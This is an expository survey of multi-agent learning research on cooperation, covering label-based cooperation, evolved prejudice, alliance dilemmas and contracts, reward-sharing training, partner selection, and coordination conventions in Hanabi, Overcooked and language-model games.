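Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation by phenotypic similarity*, proved that labels can support cooperation without local interaction, even if agents with the right label are free not to help. In their model, every agent interacts with every other. Each label is a whole number. An offspring inherits its parent's label, except that the label goes up by one with probability v and down by one with probability v. Cooperators give up c of their own payoff to add b to the payoff of an agent with exactly their label. Defectors help nobody. An offspring also inherits its parent's strategy, except that with probability u it picks one at random.

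Cooperators do better than defectors on average if

b·g − c·z > (b − c)·h

Here z is the probability that two random agents share a label, and g is the probability that they share both label and strategy. The third quantity, h, is the probability that two agents share a label while a third, whatever its label, has the same strategy as the first. Rearranged, the condition is b/c > (z − h)/(g − h). For a population of N agents in the most favourable case, z − h is about 0.933·N·u·z and g − h is about 0.433·N·u·z. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

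b/c > 1 + 2/√3 ≈ 2.15

This threshold assumes a large population and weak selection, meaning payoffs affect the number of offspring only slightly. Changes of strategy must be rare (N·u far below 1) and changes of label common (N·v far above 1). The labels must also lie along a single line. With labels that vary in infinitely many dimensions, the threshold falls to 1, so help meets it whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. If labels hardly ever change, the threshold rises without limit.

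Fast-changing labels favour cooperators because two agents with the same label probably had a recent common ancestor, so neither line has had much time to change strategy. Hammond and Axelrod's model had only four labels, which changed no faster than the strategies, so a shared label did not reliably indicate a recent common ancestor. Labels alone failed to sustain cooperation, even though the benefit was three times the cost, above the theorem's threshold of 2.15. This does not contradict the theorem, because it applies when strategy changes are rare and these were far from rare. If we put 2,500 agents and a 0.5% chance of a strategy change into Antal and colleagues' formula, the threshold is about 6, even with labels changing as fast as possible. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways.

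The theorem guarantees that cooperators will outnumber defectors in the long-run average, but most encounters may still end without help. With 10,000 agents and v at 0.25, two random agents share a label only about 0.7% of the time, so even in a population of cooperators, agents would refuse to help nearly everyone they met.

### When prejudice becomes the label

An agent that refuses to help outsiders may simply be saving its own resources. *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018) models a more hostile attitude, in which agents think worse of outsiders than their conduct deserves. Each of the 100 agents has a fixed trait, which places it in a sub-population, and a prejudice level α between 0 and 1, which it can change by copying others. Agents belong to the same group only if they have the same trait and the same prejudice level.

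Agents decide whom to help by reputation, which rises when they help and falls when they refuse without good reason. The dominant rule came to be helping anyone whose reputation is at least as good as one's own. But an agent first multiplies an outsider's reputation by 1 − α, where α is the agent's level of prejudice. An agent with reputation 2 and α = 0.5 therefore counts an outsider's reputation of 3 as 1.5 and refuses to help. Its own group shares the prejudice and regards the refusal as justified, so the agent loses reputation only with those outside the group.

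All agents started without prejudice, which entered only through random changes. When Whitaker and colleagues also let agents evolve how often they interacted with their own group and how often they copied from it, both tendencies became strong and prejudice spread within 10,000 generations. Prejudiced agents didn't give up payoff to help outsiders but still received help from their own group, while unprejudiced agents went on helping outsiders who gave nothing back. Cooperation rose at the same time, but mostly within groups.

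Prejudice stayed low when Whitaker and colleagues set the share of partners from outside an agent's group at 90%. Agents then depended on help from outsiders, so a bad reputation among outsiders harmed them. Average prejudice was also lower when agents copied from the whole population rather than from their own group, even when they dealt mainly with insiders, although strong prejudice still appeared occasionally. Prejudice also fell when agents gave up less to help others.

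Reversing prejudice was harder than preventing it. In a population that began fully prejudiced, having more sub-populations lowered average prejudice only when nine in ten partners were outsiders. The few agents that lost their prejudice by chance needed help from unprejudiced outsiders, which were easier to find when there were more sub-populations.

With two sub-populations, a 90/10 split produced much more prejudice than an even split when half of all interactions and half of all copying took place within sub-populations. Agents in a small group are more likely to copy a profitable prejudice, and copying across the population then spread it to the large group.

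Populations with the same level of cooperation can differ widely in prejudice. Whitaker and colleagues found a cooperation level of about 0.7 both in populations that mixed widely, where average prejudice was no higher than 0.1, and in populations that kept to themselves, where it was between 0.6 and 0.7. Distinguishing the two would require recording whom agents helped as well as how often.

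## Alliances among reward-seeking agents in games of three or more

Alliances are harder to form than the cliques described so far. Skyrms and Pemantle's agents lost nothing by returning to the same host, but allies have to give something up for each other, and each could take the other's help and give nothing back. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) showed that this temptation keeps ordinary reward-learning agents from forming alliances even in very small games, but that the agents do form them once they can sign contracts. This experiment and the others from 2019 and 2020 described below are early work with few agents.

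Hughes and colleagues studied zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is a loss for the others. In a two-player game such as chess, the players have no reason to cooperate, and each has a strategy that guarantees it a certain average result whatever its opponent does. With three players, two can gain together at the third's expense, and a strategy's success depends on who sides with whom.

### Why an alliance is a dilemma

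In the game Odd One Out, each of three players chooses heads or tails without seeing the others' choices. A player whose choice differs from the other two wins a prize of 1. If all three choices match, the players split the prize. (The payoffs add up to 1 rather than 0, but this doesn't change how anyone should play.) Suppose player C always chooses heads. The table shows what A and B get, with A's payoff first.

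| | B chooses heads | B chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses heads** | 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 |
| **A chooses tails** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If C chooses heads, A and B can limit C to a third of the prize by also choosing heads. But if B chooses heads, A can win the whole prize by choosing tails, and if B chooses tails, A gets nothing either way. So A never does worse by choosing tails, and the same is true for B. If both choose tails, C is the odd one out and wins the whole prize.

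Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma. To find one, they fix the behaviour of all but two players and examine the game between those two. It is a dilemma if each player prefers mutual cooperation both to mutual defection and to cooperating with a defector, yet has a reason to defect. The reason can be greed, as in Odd One Out, where a player gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator but only a third for mutual cooperation. It can also be fear, as in Matching, where three matching choices give each player a third, but a player whose choice differs from the other two gets nothing and they get a half each. If C always chooses heads, A and B can leave C with nothing by both choosing tails, but if only one of them chooses tails, that player gets nothing.

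To see how common such dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 games of this form, each with two random payoffs, p for being alone in choosing one action and q for being alone in choosing the other. (Odd One Out has p = q = 1, as in the paper's appendix. The main text gives q = 0, which contradicts the game's rules.) They tried eleven fixed strategies for the third player, and in 54% of the games at least one of these created an alliance dilemma for the other two. Of the games with a dilemma, 12% had a strict one, meaning that the pair also earned more in total when both cooperated than when one exploited the other.

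The payoffs in Odd One Out show why learners fail to form the alliance. Let x be the probability that A chooses heads, and y the probability that B does. If C always chooses heads, A's average payoff is

xy/3 + (1 − x)y = y(1 − 2x/3)

As long as B sometimes chooses heads, A's expected reward falls as A chooses heads more often. A learner that adjusts its probabilities to raise its own reward therefore chooses heads less and less. B does the same, and C ends up with the whole prize. The learners in Hughes and colleagues' simulations tended towards this outcome, although small differences in their starting probabilities or learning rates led to very different paths. If A and B each chose heads three quarters of the time, they would get 3/8 each. They don't learn to do this because each treats the other's behaviour as fixed and ignores how its own changes will affect what the other learns next.

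Unless the learners in Matching started out in the alliance, they ended up copying C and got a third each instead of a half. In Odd One Out, two players can make the same choice and lose even without a stubborn third player. When all three learn, one drifts towards heads and another towards tails, and the third then joins one of them.

### Gifts and contracts

Hughes and colleagues found the same failure in a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or discard it. After 15 turns, the player with the most chips gets a reward of 1, split equally if players tie. If everyone discards, each player gets a third. If two players give each other their chips, they get a half each and the other player gets nothing. But a player that accepts its ally's chips and discards its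 own can win outright.

Three neural networks trained on this game learned to discard all their chips. One was then replaced with a program that copied the first network's moves. The first network began giving its chips away because it always got chips back, and the pair reached the two-way draw. A network could learn to benefit from a partner that already reciprocated, but the three networks could not develop reciprocity on their own.

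The researchers then added a contract channel. At every step, each agent could offer a contract that named a partner, an action for that partner and an action it promised to take itself, or it could offer none. If two agents offered the same contract, it became binding, and the game blocked any action that would break it. The agents had to learn from the game's ordinary rewards which contracts to offer.

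When only two agents had the channel, they consistently reached a two-way draw and the third got nothing. When all three had it, they competed to be in the winning pair. During training, their rewards fluctuated, while they discarded fewer chips and signed more contracts. Across 50 test games, players that signed more contracts to give chips also tended to collect more chips. Nobody had told the agents to exclude anyone, but because the prize was fixed, a pair could gain only if the third player lost.

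Binding contracts avoid the problem of trust by making betrayal impossible. In a further version, agents could break their promises, but an agent that failed to do what it had promised within six steps received a penalty of 1. This version was harder to learn because agents act at random at the start of training and break many contracts. They learn that signing leads to punishment and stop signing before they are able to keep a promise. Hughes and colleagues got round this by having the game repeatedly pick a random contract for two uncommitted agents and make each of them offer it with a probability of at least one half.

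With this push, the agents first signed contracts to discard, which they were already doing, and later contracts to exchange gifts. Pairs again ended up with half each and left the third agent with nothing. The agents gave fewer gifts than under binding contracts, probably because they sometimes broke their agreements.

Later work has changed who must agree to a contract. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others propose and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, they all carry out their proposals. If anyone declines, all are free to act as they like. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and the best one for both players. The learners also take into account how their proposals affect the others' willingness to commit, an effect the learners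 in Odd One Out ignored. In tests on several social dilemmas, these learners did better than independent learners and than learners with reward-transfer contracts or a mediator.

Requiring everyone's consent should also prevent the alliances in Gifting. The prize is fixed, so any plan that gives two players more must give the third less, and the third does better to refuse. The contracts of Hughes and colleagues needed only two players to agree, so players could use them to exclude someone.

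Language models can also write the terms of a contract themselves. In *CoopEval* (2026), each model drafts a contract and the group picks one by approval voting, in which a voter may support several drafts. The models in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) negotiate before anyone moves, agreeing which tiles each will cover for the other. The designers added these contracts because agents were reluctant to rely on a partner's future help when exchanges were non-binding.

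### Sharing rewards without knowing with whom

Contracts need someone to enforce them. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, got learners to form teams without contracts by changing their training rewards. The method, randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP), gives agents part of one another's rewards during training. The shares change in every episode, and the agents are uncertain about their size. In the tests, each agent receives only its own reward.

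Before each training episode, the program divides the agents into groups. Five agents allow seven sets of group sizes, from one group of five to five agents on their own, and the program picks among these with equal probability. Within a group, each agent gets a random weight between 0 and 1 for every member, including itself. The program then scales the agent's weights so that they add up to 1. All weights on agents outside the group are 0. If T(i, j) is agent i's weight on agent j, and r(j) is the reward that j earns in the game, agent i learns from

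T(i, 1)·r(1) + T(i, 2)·r(2) + … + T(i, n)·r(n)

Baker calls the table of all the weights the reward transformation matrix. Suppose D and E form a group of two, and D draws 0.6 for itself and 0.2 for E. After scaling, its weights are 0.75 and 0.25. In Baker's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator loses 2. If D defects while E cooperates, D's training reward is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 2.5, more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. If D's weight on itself were below two thirds, it would get less from defecting than from cooperating. Group members therefore share only some of their interests, and some have good reason to betray each other.

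The agents don't see the true weights. Each agent sees every weight with a random error added:

observed weight = T(i, j) + error

The program draws a typical error size between 0 and a maximum, σ_max, separately for each agent and each relationship, so D may have a good idea of how much it shares E's rewards while E has almost no idea. Each agent knows how unreliable each of its readings is.

An agent that can't tell whether another is a friend can find out by watching what it does. Baker hoped this uncertainty would teach agents to respond to each other's behavior, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it did. Learners trained on purely selfish rewards always defected. RUSP agents, tested with selfish rewards, cooperated with each other, and they defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

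The agents had to differ in how uncertain they were. When both saw the same noisy weights, they ended up always defecting. When they saw different noisy weights but were equally uncertain, they cooperated, but often kept cooperating with a program that never cooperated in return. Baker also found it crucial that agents sometimes trained against older versions of themselves, which gave them more varied opponents.

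RUSP agents learned to judge others they had never played. In one test, an agent watched two others play the prisoner's dilemma, then played one of them in the last round. The observer defected much more often against a player that had always defected than against one that had always cooperated. Agents trained without uncertainty never learned this. RUSP agents had more trouble tracking an agent's reputation over a longer series of encounters, and did so far from perfectly.

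### Pairs in Prisoner's Buddy

To study alliances, Baker designed a game for five players called Prisoner's Buddy. In each round, every agent chooses another agent or sits out.

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Two agents choose each other | 2 to each |
| An agent's choice goes unreturned | −2 to the agent, 1 to the one it chose |
| An agent chooses nobody | 0 |

Suppose Alice and Bob have been choosing each other. If Alice and Eve now choose each other while Bob still chooses Alice, Alice gets 2 from the new partnership and 1 from Bob, who loses 2. So Alice can gain by betraying her ally if she finds a new one first. Because five is odd, someone is always without a partner and may be available.

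Learners with purely selfish rewards formed no teams and earned nothing. The payoffs may explain this. If all five agents choose at random, a choice is returned one time in four, so choosing someone earns 2/4 − 6/4 = −1 on average, while choosing nobody earns 0. Agents can learn to choose nobody before any pair forms, much as the agents in Gifting stopped signing contracts before they could keep them. Between rounds, Baker gave the agents four steps without reward in which they could show whom they meant to choose, but the selfish learners still formed no teams.

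RUSP agents, again tested with selfish rewards, divided into pairs. The first pairs to form often lasted for nearly the whole episode, which had about ten rewarded rounds on average. Training with higher uncertainty made the pairs more stable. The pairs resemble those in Skyrms and Pemantle's friendship models, but the agents in those models could not betray each other.

### Two against one in Oasis

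Baker's other test of team formation, Oasis, is a simulated physical world in which three agents move around, eat and fight. Each agent loses 1 unit of health per step and can hold at most 20. The only food pellet provides between 2.1 and 2.7 units per step, enough for two agents but not for three. An attack takes 5 units from its target. An agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive and a penalty of 100 when it dies, after which it waits at the edge for 100 steps before it can return.

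Two agents can survive by keeping the third away from the food. Suppose Alice and Bob drive Eve off, but Bob gets hurt in the fight. When Eve comes back with full health, Alice may have an incentive to join her against Bob.

Among selfish learners, deaths were spread fairly evenly over the three agents. RUSP agents earned more on average and died less often, but their deaths became less evenly distributed as training went on. With σ_max at 1.0, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Baker concludes that two agents had formed a coalition and mostly kept the third from the food. The higher average reward doesn't reveal this, because it doesn't show which agent was dying.

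Baker calls the Oasis results preliminary. Agents trained in fixed teams of two against one controlled the food consistently and earned more than the RUSP agents, so better alliances were possible than the ones the RUSP agents found. The RUSP agents also needed many training iterations before they showed signs of teams, and a thousand iterations in Oasis amounted to about 3.8 million episodes.

### How far the training groups explain the teams

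RUSP teams are a borderline case of emergence, which requires that agents are neither told to produce the pattern nor directly rewarded for it. In the tests, agents form teams even though nobody assigns them partners, they gain nothing from an ally's success, and their inputs about relationships correctly show this. But in training they belonged to groups, and helping a group member often raised their own reward.

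In Oasis, the program divides the three agents into one group of three, a pair and a single agent, or three single agents, with equal probability. About a third of the training episodes therefore contained a hidden pair that shared rewards while the third agent was on its own, the same division that appeared in the tests.

Baker also trained agents for Prisoner's Buddy without groups, so every agent put some weight on every other agent's reward. The resulting teams were less stable. Baker suspected that agents trained in groups learn to create groups when none exist, but could not confirm this directly. The comparison shows that the hidden groups contributed to team stability, but they cannot explain which agents paired up in a given test or why those agents stayed together when their rewards were no longer linked.

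The readiness to form teams therefore seems to come largely from the training, while the particular alliances emerge during play. The selfish learners provide better evidence on whether alliances arise when nobody designs for them. They formed none in Gifting or Prisoner's Buddy, and showed no sign of one in Oasis.

### Choosing partners by their record

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) kept the rewards selfish and let the agents choose whom to play. In each round, every agent sees what each of the others did last and picks one of them for a single game of the prisoner's dilemma. The chosen agent cannot refuse. Each agent learns separately how to choose and how to play, using Q-learning with neural networks in place of tables.

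When an agent decides how to play, its only information is its partner's last action, which may have been towards another agent. This leaves four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last action (tit-for-tat) or do the opposite (reverse tit-for-tat).

With random pairing, the agents quickly learned to defect and kept defecting. With partner choice, they also defected at first, because they had not yet learned to choose partners well. After about 2,500 episodes, they were picking partners that had just cooperated and exploiting them. From about 5,000 episodes, more agents used tit-for-tat and exploitation declined. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome at about 10,000 episodes, by which time 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game. After 15,000 episodes, the population had largely settled, with most agents playing tit-for-tat.

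Partner choice gives cooperators more chances to earn reward because other agents choose them more often. At first, though, most of the agents that choose them are defectors. Tit-for-tat makes exploitation risky, since a defector that sees only a cooperative last move can't tell a tit-for-tat player from an agent that always cooperates. But a tit-for-tat player that has just punished a defector looks like a defector itself, so it is less likely to be chosen in the next round. In the third of the four phases that Anastassacos and colleagues describe, agents that always cooperated therefore earned the most, although they depended on others to punish defectors.

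No closed cliques appeared. Early on, most agents picked the same few cooperators, but their choices became more even as tit-for-tat spread. Agents avoided defectors because of their actions rather than their identity. Since agents saw only each other's last action, a defector needed to cooperate only once to look like an acceptable partner again.

The outcome also depended on how often the agents explored by acting at random. More exploration took the population through the phases faster but left it less cooperative at the end. With too little exploration, the agents never reached cooperation, even with twice as many episodes.

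### When leaving a bad partner pays

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out mathematically when the freedom to leave a partner makes cooperation worthwhile. Their agents are simpler than tit-for-tat players because each cooperates with a single probability y, whoever its partner is. Each agent adjusts y in the direction that raises its own reward. A partner's cooperation adds b to an agent's reward, and the agent's own defection adds c. Two agents stay together if both have just cooperated; otherwise, each draws a new partner at random. This rule is fixed in advance, so the agents learn only how often to cooperate.

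Consider two rounds. Defecting gains an agent c in each round, whatever its partner does. But if it defects in the first round, it will face a new partner in the second, who cooperates with the average probability m. If it cooperates, it keeps its partner with probability y and otherwise draws a new one, so the average chance of meeting cooperation in the second round is

average of [y² + (1 − y)m] = m + variance of y

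The variance measures how much the agents differ in their readiness to cooperate. Cooperating in the first round is therefore worth b times the variance in the second, and learning raises cooperation if

b × variance > 2c

If every agent cooperates half the time, the variance is 0, and keeping a partner has no value because all partners are alike. If half the agents always cooperate and the other half never do, the average is the same but the variance is 1/4, the maximum. The condition then requires b to be more than 8c. Russell and colleagues mention a minimum of 4c, but their formula implies the stricter limit. Longer episodes relax the requirement because a good partner can stay for more rounds.

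If pairs always stay together or always separate, the whole population ends up defecting. Staying together doesn't help because these agents can't respond to what a partner does. A rule that keeps two agents together only after both defect leaves defectors stuck with each other, and over two rounds it works just as well as the rule that rewards cooperators. Even when the condition holds, the population moves towards cooperation but never becomes fully cooperative.

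Larger populations seem to make cooperation slower to learn. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents had no fixed rules for judging one another and had to learn how to use reputations. A cooperator gave up 0.3 so that another agent gained 0.5. After 30,000 steps on networks in which a few agents have most of the links, the cooperation rate was 0.726 with 10 agents, 0.398 with 30 and 0.336 with 60. The larger populations may simply have needed more steps.

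### When agents know who their partner is

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, qualified the earlier finding that random pairing leads to defection. They placed 32 agents on 300 randomly generated networks, where each agent played only its neighbours. Nearly all agents ended up defecting on most densely connected networks, but defection was much less widespread on sparse networks with long paths between agents. An agent with few neighbours is more likely to face the same strategy again in its next game, so it is more likely to learn that cooperating with a retaliator brings more reward than defecting. Defection also takes longer to spread when paths are long.

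They then let the agents choose partners freely, and varied how many past actions the agents could see and whether they could identify each other. When agents could not identify each other, mutual cooperation became widespread whether they saw one, five or ten past actions. It spread more slowly with the longer records, which helped defectors find agents that always cooperate and avoid those that retaliate.

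An agent that knows its partner's identity can cooperate with friends and cheat everyone else, which Kianercy and Galstyan's agents could not do. In this experiment, knowing identities mainly helped the agents that cheated. When agents saw identities and only one past action, mutual cooperation rose to about 40% of games early in training, then fell below 30% by the end. Partner choices became highly concentrated on a few agents.

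Son and colleagues explain this by how much each side has to learn. Other agents rarely choose a defector, so it plays almost only against the partner it has picked and needs to learn how to exploit just that one. Many agents choose a cooperator, so it must learn separately which of them to retaliate against, and it keeps losing until it does. A count of partner choices would make cooperators look like the centre of a clique, when many agents chose them in order to exploit them.

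When the agents could see five or ten past actions, they relied less on identity and more on behavior. They then spread their choices over more partners, and mutual cooperation rose above 50%, which was no longer significantly different from the rate in the runs without identities.

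## Conventions that work only with familiar partners

Son and colleagues' agents treated partners differently once they could tell them apart. An agent can also come to depend on one partner without being able to identify it, because it has trained with no other. Two programs that learn together may learn to pass each other on the left, and then collide with a program that learned to pass on the right. This happens even in fully cooperative games, where all players share one score and none gains from an unfamiliar partner's failure.

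The philosopher David Lewis called such a habit a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) explains that a convention in his sense settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions, and then sustains itself. Each player does best by keeping to it as long as the other does, even if another would have worked equally well.

### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game for two strangers. Each picks one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. They earn 1 if they pick the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers have no labels, so the players can only pick at random, and they match one time in ten.

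Now suppose that one of the levers gives a reward of only 0.9. Two agents trained together in self-play never choose it. They settle on one of the nine levers that give 1, say the fourth, and earn 1 every time. Agents from another training run may have settled on the seventh. Since nothing distinguishes the nine levers, agents from separate runs match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would have earned 0.9 if both had avoided this arbitrary choice and taken the 0.9 lever.

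Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, still trains an agent with a copy of itself, but in every episode it shuffles whatever the rules of the game treat as interchangeable, separately for each player. Here it shuffles the nine levers that pay 1. One player's fourth lever may be the other's seventh, so "always pull the fourth" stops working. If the agent picks from the nine with total probability p and otherwise takes the odd lever, its average reward in training is

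p²/9 + 0.9(1 − p)²

The first term covers cases where both players pick from the nine levers, where they match one time in nine. The second covers cases where both pick the odd lever. The total is 0.11 at p = 1 and 0.9 at p = 0, and no value of p gives more than 0.9. Over 30 runs, Other-Play agents earned 0.9 both with their own partners and with partners from other runs. Self-play agents earned 1 with their own partners but failed with partners from other runs.

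Other-Play requires advance knowledge of which parts of the game are interchangeable. It also ignores labels. If one lever were red, two people might both pull it for that reason alone. Such labels matter a good deal for language models.

### Secret hints in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They score up to 25 points by playing cards of five colours in the right order, and three mistakes end the game. A player can use up a hint to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. Agents that train together also give hints agreed meanings beyond the literal ones. Hu and colleagues examined a pairing of agents from different training runs in which one agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but the other took the hint to mean "play your second card".

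They trained twelve agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three runs of each. The table shows the average scores.

| Training method | With own partner | With partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods look equally good if you compare only the first column. In card prediction, agents also learn to predict whether each of their cards is playable, which encourages them to act on the literal meaning of hints. Other-Play shuffled only the colours, so agents could still develop secret meanings that don't depend on which colour is named. The worst partner among the Other-Play agents used every colour hint to mean "play the fifth card".

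Agents trained with Other-Play also scored lower with unfamiliar partners in three-player games. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that they scored 23.98 with the partners they had trained with, 17.36 with agents from other training runs and 12.18 with programs trained to imitate people. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners was much smaller for agents trained with off-belief learning, which starts from an agent that uses no conventions.

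Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. They scored 15.75 on average with the best Other-Play agent, and 45% of those games ended early through mistakes. They scored 9.15 with a leading self-play agent, and 85% of those games ended early. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. So a good score in cross-play, where agents play with partners from separate training runs, doesn't guarantee a good score with people, especially if the runs were nearly identical.

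### How much reward a stranger costs

The problem was known before the Hanabi experiments. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the same training several times, changing only the random numbers, and paired each first player with each second player. If D is the average combined reward of players from the same run, and O that of players from different runs, the proportional loss is

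(D − O)/D

In the laser tag game, an agent earns a point each time it hits the other agent twice with a beam. Each agent sees only part of the map: 17 spaces ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind.

| Game | Same run (D) | Different runs (O) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, map 2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, map 3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% |
| Laser tag, map 4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
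| Finding a path | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

For map 3, Lanctot and colleagues report a loss of 62.5%, which doesn't match their averages. The loss grew as maps got larger and the agents saw less of them. It nearly disappeared in the two games where agents could do well without adjusting to each other. Training with one partner therefore does little harm if the task needs no coordination.

Lanctot and colleagues reduced the loss by training agents in levels, each against a mixture of the policies from lower levels. On map 4, the loss fell from 72% to 25% with three levels, 16% with five and 15% with ten. With ten levels, the agents' combined reward fell slightly with familiar partners, from 20.15 to 18.72, but rose with unfamiliar ones from 5.71 to 15.90.

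### Cooking with people

In a cooperative game, a stranger's mistakes hurt both players, whereas in chess they help the opponent. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. The kitchens are cramped, so the cooks must agree on who does what and who gives way.

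Agents trained in self-play did very well with themselves but much worse with a program that imitated human players. People play less well than the agents, but most of the drop came from the agents' failure to adapt. When Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the program used in the test, that agent did far better with it than the self-play agents did.

The failures were often simple. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot. When a person started filling the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually walked in only one direction and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

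Carroll and colleagues then paired 60 people with one of three kinds of agent. The agent that had trained with an imitation of human play earned significantly more than the agents trained in self-play or in a population of learners. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned the other agents' habits and adjusted to them. When an agent follows a private convention, its partner thus has to do some of the adapting.

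### Training with varied partners

Training in a population may not help an agent that fails because it has met only one way of playing, since agents that all train with each other tend to settle on the same conventions. Population training also failed to produce good cross-play when Hu and colleagues tried it in Hanabi.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced a method called Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents separately in self-play, so each could develop its own conventions. They saved each agent at the start of training, when it had reached half its final reward, and at the end. Then they froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with every one. The frozen partners could not adapt, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

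The new agent and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per game when the partner was a program that imitated people, and 8.6 when the partner was untrained. When Strouse and colleagues trained the agent with only the 32 finished partners, leaving out their earlier versions, deliveries fell to 4.7 and 1.0 respectively. The agent therefore needed practice with partners who played badly, as well as with partners who had different conventions. Varying the partners' network designs raised the 4.7 to 7.0, but it didn't help when training included the earlier versions.

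In a study with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained through self-play, in a population, or with a model that imitated human play. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. It used the two cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

An agent can still fail with a kind of partner its training left out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to make tomato soup although onion soup scores more. A Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. All its training partners had aimed for the highest score, so they made onion soup in different ways but none preferred tomato. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners whose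 conventions were deliberately made different. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, this agent was the only one to score significantly above the average for people paired with an expert human.

### Cross-play in 2026

Most cross-play tests pair agents from different runs of a single program, although in practice different companies would write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for the cooperative game Yokai, varying the network design and technical details of the training. The study excluded half the versions because they played too poorly even with their own partners. In the remaining eleven, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from other runs of the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. Small programming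 differences therefore did no measurable harm when all agents used the same method. The study tested only one game and one method, and a single team wrote all the versions.

Language models bring habits from their general training to games they have never practised, and these habits are a new source of private conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. She can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or send a free signal by switching a light on or leaving it off. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can also end the game for a reward of 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

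Removing the wall guarantees a payoff of 5 (10 − 5). Using the light could earn 10, but only if both players already agree on what it means. If Bob is equally likely to read it correctly or incorrectly, guessing earns 0 on average. Players who have never met therefore do better by removing the wall.

Many of the models used the light anyway, and pairs of different models often scored far below 5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently treated "on" as "cat", which worked when it played with a copy of itself. In one game, playing as Alice, it wrote that the choice was arbitrary, then called its own reading the usual one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing as Bob, treated "dog" as the natural meaning of "on". Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose to remove the wall.

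Copies of the same model don't necessarily share a convention. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. Instead, it turned on the light no matter which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the signal. Changing the wording of the game, or translating it into German, also changed what several models did, although the payoffs stayed the same.

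Newer models do not always do better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues had more success when they gave every model a short text on the general principles of good coordination. The models then consistently took the safe 5. Like Other-Play, this approach requires designers to agree on a method beforehand, though not on how to play any particular game.

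### A signal for recognising a teammate

In all these games, agents trained together fail with strangers by accident. In *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels*, Goodman (2018) gave two learners a reason to recognise each other and treat everyone else worse. The learners entered a prisoner's dilemma tournament with five fixed programs: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and three that cooperated until the other player defected (tit-for-tat, a more forgiving version, and one that never forgave). Each pair of players met in one match of several rounds. The player with the highest total received every player's points, the others got nothing, and the two learners shared any prize that either won.

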